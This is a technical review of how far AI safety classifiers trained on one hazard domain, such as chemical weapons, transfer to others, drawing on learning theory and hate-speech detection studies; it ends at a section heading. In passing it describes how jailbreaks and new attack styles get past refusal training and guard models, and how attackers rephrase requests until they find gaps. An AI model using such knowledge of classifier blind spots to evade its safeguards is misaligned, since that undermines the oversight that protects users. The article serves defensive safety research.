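# How far safety classifiers trained on one hazard domain generalize to others

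## What a safety classifier does and what it means for one to transfer

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a model that scores how dangerous a user's request or an AI system's answer is. When the score is high enough, the system blocks the exchange, hands it to a weaker model or logs it for review. Companies add these classifiers to chatbots already trained to refuse dangerous requests, because users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past that training. Many classifiers cover a single hazard domain, which is a kind of danger defined by its subject, such as chemical weapons, biology, cybersecurity or fraud. Tests can show whether a classifier built for one domain also works in another, but people mean several different things by "works", and the answer depends on which they mean.

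### Scores and thresholds

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described a system of this kind in unusual detail in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their input classifier reads the user's prompt. Their output classifier reads the answer as the chatbot writes it, and after every token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Both classifiers are language models trained further on synthetic data, which another language model wrote from a set of rules called a constitution. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved to an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless without the question.

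Developers choose the threshold by testing. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. One limit allowed at most 0.5% extra false alarms on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot use. The resulting threshold is tuned to one kind of hazard and one kind of harmless traffic, so it isn't guaranteed to work for others.

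Systems differ in how they handle requests that score above the threshold. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a flagged biology request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Cunningham and colleagues screen all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and pass about a tenth of the traffic to one that uses more, so a false alarm at the first stage only adds computing time.

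### Recall, false positives and rare events

Four numbers describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. Recall is the share of dangerous items it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either is low.

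Recall looks only at dangerous items and the false-positive rate only at harmless ones, so neither depends on how common danger is. Precision and F1 do, and the effect is enormous. Take a million conversations of which 10 are dangerous, and a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. On average it catches 9.5 of the 10. It also flags 0.4% of the other 999,990, which is about 4,000 harmless conversations. Of all its flags, then, 9.5 in roughly 4,010 are right, or 0.24%. The same classifier looks superb on a benchmark that is half dangerous and half harmless:

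| | A million conversations | A balanced benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous items | 10 | 500 |
| Harmless items | 999,990 | 500 |
| Dangerous items caught | 9.5 | 475 |
| Harmless items flagged | 4,000 | 2 |
| Precision | 0.24% | 99.6% |
| F1 score | 0.005 | 0.97 |

Computer security has long had this problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits Axelsson with the basic arithmetic for intrusion detectors, and cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. For the same reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) rejects F1 and measures recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%. That rate is workable for comparing monitors, but it would mean 100,000 false alarms in the million conversations above.

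The invented classifier is similar to a real one. Sharma and colleagues' system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in a test set and raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, measured on 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, notes that this increase was not statistically significant. If 10 conversations in a million are dangerous, a sample of 5,000 contains an average of 0.05 dangerous conversations. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about false positives from ordinary traffic, but almost nothing about recall. To measure recall, someone has to write or collect dangerous test prompts, which they can do only for hazards they have already thought of.

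The arithmetic also explains why developers define harm narrowly. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.24% to 0.25%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05%, the share of production traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged, would raise it to 1.9%. A direct way to reduce false positives is to put less content in scope. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, describes classifiers that block "a narrow class of harmful information", at first only about biological weapons, and that do not aim to block single facts anyone can look up. By contrast, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It later rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses and retrained the classifier, and in its tests the number of rerouted biology requests fell by about 85%.

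Developers also build narrowness into the training data. In the data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available guard model, 35.0% of the records are harmful and 47.9% are harmless near-misses, each close to the edge of some rule. Near-misses teach a classifier not to flag text just because its subject is alarming. They may also make transfer less likely, because a classifier trained well on them passes whatever falls just outside its definition, and some of that could belong to another hazard.

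### Three things that can transfer

Suppose a company has trained a classifier on requests for help forging concert tickets. Months later, it learns that people are using its chatbot to help them steal protected orchids from nature reserves.

*Transfer of the classifier* means that the ticket classifier, unchanged and at its old threshold, catches requests for help stealing orchids. It might well flag "How do I dig up a lady's slipper without the ranger noticing?", since ticket forgers also ask how to go unnoticed. The company would then have been protected against orchid theft before it knew it needed to be. This standard is demanding because the classifier could score every thief's request above every grower's and still catch no thieves, if all those scores fell below the threshold the company chose for tickets.

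*Transfer of the representation* concerns what the classifier has learned internally. A language model turns each text into lists of numbers called activations. The ticket classifier might give orchid theft a low score even though a pattern in its activations, roughly "this person wants to get away with something", distinguishes thieves' requests from growers'. Thirty labelled orchid requests might then be enough to train a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations. The company would still have to know that orchid theft exists, but it would need very little data about it.

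*Transfer of the method* means that the company repeats the whole procedure. It writes rules about orchids, has a language model generate thousands of examples, and trains a second classifier without using the ticket classifier. If the new classifier works well, the method has transferred.

Claims of flexibility in this field are often about the method of building classifiers. Sharma and colleagues say that updating the constitution lets them adapt quickly to new threats, and they built classifiers from two constitutions, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a different one for chemical weapons. This is decent evidence that the method can be reused on closely related subjects, but it is no evidence of how either classifier would score a request for help with fraud.

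### Other changes that go by the name "out of distribution"

Researchers call test data "out of distribution" when it differs from the training data. The difference can be a new hazard, but it can also be a new attack style, language, or format. For example, a request for help forging tickets could be phrased as a scene from a play, written in Welsh, or spread over forty steps of work by an AI agent, and the hazard would still be ticket forgery.

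A change in attack style alone can sharply reduce a classifier's performance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared results on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, an open guard model, scored 91.0% on the public prompts but 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points. One possible cause is that the public prompts had leaked into training data, in which case the 91.0% was not a fair measure.

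Transfer also depends on format. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model designed to work across formats, tests whether a model represents the same case similarly when it appears as a prompt, a conversation or an agent's record of actions. The base guard model's nearest match was the same case in another format only 3.0% of the time, compared with 43.1% after training aimed at this problem. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a probe trained on long agent sessions on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless single requests. Classifiers built from full language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

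Developers can address these three changes by rewriting examples they already have. This doesn't work for a new hazard, because rewording requests about ticket forgery doesn't produce examples of orchid theft. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased their training data, and a dangerous request remains dangerous in French. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It describes a system that updates the guard model of the security company Sangfor and treats attacks "novel in form" separately from harms "novel in content". For a new form, the system applies the new style to old requests and keeps the old labels. For a new harm, it needs at least 30 fresh examples and a description before it can generate anything.

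Two further usages can mislead a reader. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, report "out-of-domain" results, but their domains are data sources: they held back two public datasets and trained on seven others. On the held-back data, one retrained guard model's F1 score for unsafe content fell from 91.26 to 36.94, while its accuracy fell only from 88.99% to 81.45%. F1 depends on the share of unsafe items, so part of its drop may reflect a different mix of safe and unsafe items. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from a list of harms and tested whether models could tell that an unsafe item belonged to none of those left. Models such as GPT-4o-mini tended to assign the item to one of the remaining categories, but a model that misnames a hazard this way may still detect that the item is unsafe.

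### Why transfer would be worth having

New hazards turn up after release. Ming and colleagues mention a bank that noticed the guard model was letting through requests for help with gambling, a subject it had never been trained on. Updating the model by hand took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Their automated system takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, counted from when people confirm the problem. Until then, any protection comes from the classifier's transfer to the new hazard.

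Finding thirty good examples is harder for weapons than for gambling, because few people can write or check them and much of what those people know is secret. To build a classifier for nuclear weapons questions, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency. Agency staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let them share it. Because the agency could not share secrets and Anthropic could not share user conversations, they tested the classifier on a few hundred synthetic prompts. Developers would have less to start with when building a classifier for a hazard without such a partnership.

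The case for expecting transfer is that people with bad intentions use similar language whatever the subject, such as when they ask how to avoid detection, get round a control or hurt a particular person. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) offers some support. When the researchers removed a risk topic from training, their guard model did about as well on that topic as a fully trained version in three cases out of four, and they conclude that it learns general signals of unsafe behaviour. However, the dataset includes categories such as copyright violations, which can be recognised without specialist knowledge of a field like chemistry.

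However, the danger in a request often lies in its technical content and can't be detected from its tone. "What soil keeps a lady's slipper alive for three days in a suitcase?" could come from a thief or from a botanist moving house. In biology, harmful and legitimate work often involve the same steps. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Sharma and colleagues also found that their chemical-weapons classifiers raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry-related questions than on general traffic. Since those questions were harmless, the most likely explanation is that the classifiers respond partly to the chemistry itself, which is absent from a request about fraud.

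Mo and colleagues go further and argue that different threats need "distinct decision boundaries" that a single model struggles to learn. Their example is an agent that deletes emails without permission, which breaks a safety rule even though nothing in the text resembles harmful content. Their results only modestly support the argument. A single 4-billion-parameter guard model trained on all the hazards had an F1 score of 91.38 for unsafe content, while their router with a team of specialist models scored 91.45. One model can evidently learn many boundaries when it has examples of each. Without examples, its performance depends on how much the new domain resembles the old one, and learning theory uses that resemblance to set an upper bound on the classifier's error.

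## What the theory of distribution shift predicts

In learning theory, the source domain is where a classifier's training data comes from, and the target domain is where the classifier is used. A domain in this sense is a mix of inputs together with a rule for labelling them, so a company that rewrites its content policy creates a new domain even if its users stay the same. How much a classifier's error can grow between source and target depends on whether the inputs change, the rule changes, or both.

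### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, the mix of texts p(x) changes but the correct label for any given text, p(y | x), stays the same, where x is a text and y is its correct label, harmful or harmless. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. A safety classifier goes through covariate shift when a chatbot built for offices launches in schools and the texts are about homework instead of invoices.

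In label shift, the share of harmful items, p(y), changes, but the distribution of texts within the harmful and harmless classes, p(x | y), stays the same. Suppose a forum for ticket forgers recommends a chatbot, and forgery requests rise from 10 in a million to 1,000 in a million. The invented classifier still has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, but its precision rises from 0.24% to 19%.

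In concept shift, the texts stay the same but the correct labels change. For example, a company that used to allow questions about picking locks might decide to block them. A classifier trained under the old policy would still allow those questions, which would now be an error.

A new hazard can cause covariate shift or concept shift, depending on the old training data. If the ticket company's training set contains nothing about orchids, the first requests for help stealing them cause covariate shift. If the developers included some of these requests but labelled them harmless because the classifier was only meant for tickets, the new hazard causes concept shift, since the labels have to change and the classifier has already learned the wrong ones.

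Concept shift is also the hardest kind to notice. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models that classify rows of tables, scrambling the correct labels of a test batch sharply reduced accuracy, but the shift detector performed the same as with no shift because the inputs hadn't changed. Changing the class proportions barely affected accuracy, yet the detector detected the change wherever the inputs moved substantially. Similarly, the alarm in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) responds to changes in the share of harmful prompts as well as changes in wording, so it can go off when the classifier's performance hasn't dropped.

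### The Ben-David bound

The best-known result on how far error can grow comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every classifier in a given family, such as all the possible settings of one neural network:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Error is the share of items that the classifier labels wrongly. Developers can measure source error on training data they held back.

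Divergence measures the differences between the two domains that this family of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers in the family disagree with each other at some rate in the source and some rate in the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so developers can estimate the divergence from raw text by training a classifier to tell the domains apart.

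The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both domains, and training on the source is unlikely to produce a good one for the target. Calculating λ requires target labels, which a developer facing a new hazard lacks.

Suppose a developer builds a classifier only for chemical weapons, as has happened in practice. One in ten training items is a harmful cyber request, such as one for ransomware, which the developer labels harmless because another team handles cyber. The developer then uses the classifier in a product where half of all items are harmful cyber requests, and now wants them blocked. All other kinds of items keep the same labels and relative proportions.

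A classifier that learned its training data perfectly has a source error of 0. In the new product it still catches every chemical-weapons request but misses every cyber request, so its target error is 0.5 and its recall on cyber is 0.

A classifier that flags only chemistry and one that flags chemistry and cyber disagree only about cyber requests, which make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target. The divergence is therefore 0.4, since no other pair of classifiers has a larger gap when the texts differ only in their share of cyber requests. The best single classifier for the source and target together flags chemistry and cyber. It gets 10% of the source wrong and none of the target, so λ is 0.1. The bound is 0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which equals the actual target error.

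Two variations lead to the same bound by other routes:

| Cyber requests in the training data | Cyber requests in use | ½ × divergence | λ | Bound | Target error of a perfect source classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, labelled harmless | 50%, harmful | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 50%, harmful | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 0.5 |
| 50%, labelled harmless | 50%, harmful | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

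When the training data contains no cyber requests, the classifier might catch all of them or none, and the bound is the same in either case. A developer who includes cyber requests in the training data as harmless examples gives up the chance that the classifier will catch them. Developers of narrow safety classifiers have good reasons to label cyber requests this way.

The proof is short. Call the trained classifier h and the best single classifier for both domains b.

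1. Whenever h gets a target item wrong, either b gets it wrong too or h and b disagree. So h's target error is at most b's target error plus the rate at which h and b disagree in the target.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus half the divergence, because half the divergence is the largest gap possible for any pair.
3. Whenever h and b disagree about a source item, one of them is wrong, since there are only two labels. So they disagree in the source at most as often as h's source error plus b's source error.

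Adding these up gives h's source error plus half the divergence plus λ, which is the sum of b's two errors. In the chemistry example, the steps are 0.5 ≤ 0 + 0.5, then 0.5 ≤ 0.1 + 0.4, then 0.1 ≤ 0 + 0.1. Every step is an equality, so the bound is exact.

The bound is loose on real data. Developers have samples of text rather than whole distributions, so the full theorem adds a margin of 4√((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m). Here m is the number of unlabelled texts from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. A linear classifier that takes 999 numbers as input has a VC dimension of 1,000. With a million texts from each domain and δ at 5%, the margin alone is 0.68, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate expected from random guessing. The bound helps show what transfer depends on, but a developer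 can't plug in numbers and get a guarantee.

### What no algorithm can do without target labels

The bound applies to any classifier, however it was trained. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can reliably find an unusually good classifier by first studying unlabelled target texts. If the divergence and λ are both small, ordinary training on the source is enough. If either is large, then however much data an algorithm gets, there are targets on which it has at least a 50% chance of misclassifying half the texts or more, even under pure covariate shift.

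The orchid example shows why. Suppose the ticket company has the same labelled ticket requests and the same unlabelled orchid questions in two worlds. Everybody asking about orchids is a thief in one world and a gardener in the other. The algorithm receives identical data in both, so it produces the same classifier. The classifier's error rate on the orchid questions is the share it flags in the gardeners' world and the share it passes in the thieves' world. These two rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

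In that story, the orchid questions look nothing like the ticket requests, so the divergence is large. A small divergence isn't enough by itself either. In the paper's example, harmless source items and harmful target items alternate along a line. Any stretch of the line contains about as many items from each domain, so the divergence is close to zero. But if a classifier can only cut the line in one place, moving the cut fixes mistakes in one domain and makes about as many in the other. Its two error rates add up to about 1 wherever the cut falls, so λ is close to 1. Dual-use biology may be a little like this, with vaccine makers and weapon makers asking similar questions.

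The piano keys technically satisfy covariate shift because no item appears in both domains, so none changes its label. The same is true of most real prompts, which people rarely repeat word for word. The assumption that each text keeps its label therefore rules out very little. Transfer depends on whether some classifier in the family can handle both domains, which λ measures.

One popular remedy is reweighting, which gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues built two tasks with identical training data and identical unlabelled target data. With enough data, reweighting cut the target error from 100% to almost zero in one task and raised it from almost zero to 100% in the other. In the chemistry example, reweighting would bring cyber requests up to half of the training data. Half the divergence would fall from 0.4 to 0, but λ would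 rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and training would put more weight on letting ransomware requests through.

Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which unlabelled data provably reduces the number of labelled source examples an algorithm needs. But it also shows that, even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

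A few target labels make a large difference, because a single labelled orchid question shows which world the company is in. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training that gives a weight α to errors on target examples and 1 − α to errors on source examples. This weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + λ). In the chemistry example, this limit is 0.5 with no weight on the target and 0.1 with a weight of 0.8. But putting a heavy weight on only thirty target examples makes the result depend on which thirty were sampled.

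### Matching features across domains

The bound also inspired training methods that try to reduce the divergence between domains. They train a network to turn texts or images into features that look the same in both domains, and then classify those features. In a domain-adversarial network, one part learns the features while another is trained to predict from them which domain an item came from. Training continues until the second part can no longer predict the domain.

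Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that matching the domains can make transfer worse. In their example, source items are numbers between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 for those above −½. Target items are numbers between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 for those below 1½. A classifier that answers 1 for everything between −½ and 1½ gets every item in both domains right. Adding 1 to each source number and subtracting 1 from each target number spreads both domains evenly from 0 to 1, so the divergence is zero. But numbers in the upper half should now get a 1 if they came from the source and a 0 if they came from the target, and the reverse is true in the lower half. Every classifier's two error rates therefore add up to 1, which raises λ from 0 to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets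 every target item wrong.

The same thing must happen to some degree whenever the share of harmful items differs between the domains. If the features match exactly, a classifier that uses only those features flags the same share of items in both. Suppose half of the training examples are harmful and the classifier gets all of them right. It will flag half of the live traffic, and if 1% of that traffic is harmful, at least 49% of all traffic will be false alarms. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general result. When L is at least as large as F, source error plus target error is at least ½(L − F)², where L and F are the Jensen-Shannon distances (from 0 to 1) between the two domains' label shares and between their features. Their formula gives a weaker minimum in this example, 14% instead of 49%, but it also applies when the features match only partly.

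They saw the effect in practice when they trained domain-adversarial networks to read digits from one dataset and tested them on another. Accuracy on the target rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations, then slowly fell while accuracy on the source kept improving. Also in 2019, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* argued that matching is often far too strict a goal and throws information away. It proposed measuring how much of the target the source data covers. This seems a more natural measure for a new hazard, since training data with a thousand times more ticket requests than orchid requests may still contain enough about orchids.

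### Whether special training methods help

The theory so far concerns domain adaptation, where the developer has at least unlabelled texts from the target domain. No such texts exist before a new hazard appears. Researchers call this harder problem domain generalization. The developer trains a classifier on several known domains and hopes it works on an unseen one. Most of the many methods for this look for what stays constant across the training domains.

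*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested eight domain generalization methods against ordinary training, which pools all the training data and minimises the average error. The tests used seven image datasets. One of these, PACS, contains art, cartoons, photos and sketches of the same kinds of object, so a model can be trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. After 45,900 training runs, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 67.0% on unseen domains, and the other methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. The paper tried three ways of choosing each method's settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average with any of them.

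One dataset, Colored MNIST, came close to concept shift because the relation between image and label varies from domain to domain. All nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on it. Invariant risk minimisation had a clear advantage over ordinary training (70.2% against 58.5%) only when the researchers chose the settings by checking accuracy on the target domain, which requires target labels.

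Later results are somewhat more favourable to special methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combines formats such as video and sound. It calls the gains over ordinary training marginal, which seems a little harsh. The best method on each task gained about one point at judging sentiment, five at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, and eight at diagnosing motor faults. But it is hard to know which method to pick, because the one that came first on the kitchen videos came last on the motors. Training on the target domain also worked far better than any of them, with 99.9% accuracy on motor faults against 78.2% for the best special method.

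Ordinary training does well for reasons that the Ben-David bound doesn't capture. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained about 12,000 image classifiers and compared their target errors with the bound. The rank correlation was around 0.5 with λ included, but λ can't be calculated for a new domain, and without it the correlation fell to about 0.15. Source error alone had a correlation of 0.71. Many of the networks worked well in a new domain even though their features made it easy to tell the domains apart. Similarly, a classifier can easily distinguish a French request from an English one and still flag both as requests for ransomware.

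Nearly all these experiments use images, and a dog has the same label in a sketch as in a photo. A new hazard changes what the classifier has to recognise, so the results for safety classifiers could well be worse. The most transferable lesson is probably Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's remark that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled cartoons.

### Pretraining, attackers and unequal costs

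The bound assumes that a classifier learns only from the source domain. But modern safety classifiers start as language models pretrained on a large part of the internet, including a good deal of text about ransomware. In the table's case with no cyber requests in the training data, the error could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and pretraining may largely determine its actual value.

Pretraining helps with milder shifts. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found on seven text datasets that pretrained models lost much less accuracy in new domains than older kinds of model. More varied pretraining data could help, while larger models were not always more robust. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reported 14 pairs of training and test datasets on which a fine-tuned model with over 90% accuracy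 in its training domain remained accurate in the test domain. For images, the choice of pretrained model can matter more than the training method. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) compared ordinary training on PACS with a method that also uses information about the domain. The method added 1.4 points to a small pretrained model and nothing to a large one, but the large one was already about 11 points better without it.

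Some of this success may not be generalization. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that tests of pretrained models often suffer from leakage, because the pretraining data already included the supposedly new domain. A company that only needs to detect ransomware can ignore why its classifier works, but it would be wrong to treat a good result on such a familiar hazard as evidence about one that the internet has hardly discussed.

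Pretraining doesn't guarantee that a classifier will generalize, either. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a competition team that fine-tuned the pretrained model XLM-RoBERTa for a safety classification task. The model scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the competition's test data, which came from a different distribution. The team did better by asking a general-purpose language model whether each query was harmful and searching the answers for refusals, among other signals.

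The theory also assumes that the target domain is fixed. People who want dangerous help change their requests until something works, so the target domain depends on the classifier. If a classifier misses 5% of the ways to ask for ransomware, determined users will end up mostly using those, and its recall on their requests will be far below 95%. The bound still holds for whatever mix of requests results, but nobody can sample that mix before release.

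Finally, the bound weights a miss and a false alarm equally. On a million conversations of which 10 are dangerous, the invented classifier with 95% recall makes about 4,000 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms. A classifier that never flags anything makes 10 mistakes, so by this measure it is about 400 times better. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the theory to other ways of counting errors, which makes it possible to weight a miss by the harm it does. Someone still has to decide how many false alarms, such as blocked chemistry students, are as bad as one missed weapon-maker.

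A developer who cares mainly about misses can apply the original bound to harmful items alone, with dangerous chemistry requests as the source and dangerous cyber requests as the target. A classifier that flags everything is right about both, so λ is 0. But if the family also includes a classifier that flags only the chemistry requests, the two classifiers agree on every source request and disagree on every target request. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound allows the chemistry classifier to miss any share of the cyber requests, from none to all.

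## Hate speech and toxicity detectors tested on other datasets

In theory, a classifier can miss any share of a new hazard, so researchers have to measure transfer by experiment. Online abuse researchers have done this for years because they have dozens of public datasets of posts labelled hateful, offensive or harmless. In a cross-dataset test, they train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. These detectors mostly classify social media posts rather than chatbot requests, but they are the same kind of classifier. Unless otherwise noted, the scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

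### How the early scores collapsed

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete reran two of the best detectors of hateful tweets reported by 2018 and found that testing mistakes had inflated their F1 scores. Both detectors were trained on about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, labelled racist, sexist or neither. One team had let its model learn word features from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. The other had duplicated the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. Without these mistakes, the first detector's score fell from 93.1 to 73.1 and the second's from 94.5 to 79.6.

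Arango and colleagues then tested both detectors on 9,000 tweets from SemEval 2019, a competition on detecting hate speech against women and immigrants. Their scores dropped to 47.5 and 47.2. The detectors raised few false alarms but caught only about 13% of the hateful tweets.

Other models had the same problem. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained FastText, a simple text classifier, on six datasets in turn. The version trained on the Waseem dataset scored 80.5 on that dataset but only 53.0 to 61.7 on the other five. Three of the datasets came from nearly random samples of posts, and their abusive posts were mostly open insults. Detectors trained on one of these three and tested on another scored between 70 and 86. Every pairing that involved one of the other three datasets scored below 70.

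Pretraining helped less than one might hope. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, on four Twitter datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on Waseem | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 87.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Davidson | 69.3 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
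| Founta | 60.5 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 74.5 |
| OLID | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | 77.4 |

Some test sets are easier than others, so the fairest way to read the table is down each column. The OLID detector scored higher on Founta's tweets than on OLID's, and almost as high as the detector trained on Founta. But on Davidson's tweets, the Waseem detector scored 40 points lower than the detector trained on Davidson. On average, a detector trained on a different dataset scored 18 points lower than one trained on the same dataset as the test.

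### Topic words and prolific authors

Some of these detectors had learned to associate the topics of their training data with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with abuse in each dataset. Nearly all were swear words and slurs in the Founta dataset, but the Waseem list included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the tweets came from arguments about whether women should commentate on football. When they ran a detector trained on the Waseem dataset on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport, it flagged 70% of them. At most 5% of the tweets were abusive, so at least about 13 in every 14 flags were wrong.

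These topic words also inflate the score within the dataset. Removing 25 of them lowered the score from 80.5 to 74.7. Other datasets have similar shortcuts. In one, "Hollywood" was among the best predictors of abuse because of an antisemitic stereotype about who controls the media. Almost 80% of the 256 uses of "Jew" in that dataset were in abusive posts, and a detector that learns this association will flag Jewish people talking about themselves.

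Detectors can also take a shortcut by recognising authors. In the version of the Waseem dataset that Arango and colleagues collected, two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets. The researchers calculated that a classifier which only recognised those two people would score 87. When they split the data so that no user appeared in both training and testing, the two detectors scored 43.9 and 34.9, even lower than on SemEval. The source and labelling rules were the same as before. But because authors have favourite subjects, this split also changes the topics, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

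Arango and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by limiting each user to 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. The new training set was half the size, yet F1 for the hateful class on SemEval rose from about 21 to 53 for one detector and to 62 for the other. But the detectors also flagged 58% and 68% of harmless tweets, up from 4% and 7%. Since 42% of the SemEval tweets were hateful, a detector that flagged every tweet would have scored 59. Much of the gain therefore probably came from flagging more tweets, hateful or not.

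### Different definitions and different targets

Definitions of abuse also differ between datasets. Davidson's separates hate speech from offensive language, while Waseem's has labels only for racism and sexism. SemEval's annotators were meant to count only hate against women and immigrants. Researchers usually merge such labels into "abusive" and "not abusive" before a cross-dataset test, but the definitions behind them still differ. Some of the measured loss is therefore concept shift, meaning that the same post could count as abusive in the training dataset but not in the test dataset, or the reverse. No detector could score perfectly on both.

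Labels can also be wrong. Swamy and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,161 tweets in African American English from Davidson's dataset. Annotators had marked these tweets as offensive or hateful because they contained a racial slur, although the writers were using it informally within their own group. A detector that correctly classified the tweets as neither offensive nor hateful would be scored as making errors.

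The difference between datasets that matters most for safety classifiers is a new target, because hate against a new group is a little like a new hazard. Swamy and colleagues found few sexist terms in the OLID dataset. When they tested a detector trained on OLID on their other datasets, it flagged 97% of the tweets that Founta's annotators called abusive and 78% of those they called hateful, but only 43% of Waseem's sexist tweets. Many sexist remarks contain no insult that a detector could have learned from other kinds of abuse. The detector also flagged 20% of the harmless tweets in Waseem's dataset, and a stricter threshold to reduce these false positives would have lowered recall further.

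Older methods could do much worse. In *The generalization performance of hate speech detection using machine learning*, Coroiu (2019) trained a classifier based on word counts on sexist messages and tested it on racist ones. Its F1 fell from 0.8 to about 0.3. People insult women and ethnic minorities with different words, so a classifier that relies on word counts transfers poorly between the two.

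With pretrained models and consistent labels, the performance loss on a new topic can be small. *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* divides hate speech into five topics: religion, gender, racism, politics and sports. In English, models trained on one topic and tested on another performed on average 96% as well as models trained on the tested topic. In Turkish, the average was 92%. Gender and religion were the best topics to train on, and sports was the worst. This is probably the most encouraging result in the hate speech literature for the transfer of safety classifiers. It also suggests that much of the loss in other studies comes from how researchers collected and labelled their data.

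The evidence is mixed on whether datasets with a larger share of abusive posts transfer better. Swamy and colleagues concluded that they do, but in experiments by Wiegand and colleagues, two of the datasets that transferred best had the smallest shares, at 9.6% and 14.1%. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) controls for this share by resampling every dataset to 30% hate before testing transfer between targeted groups.

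### HateCheck

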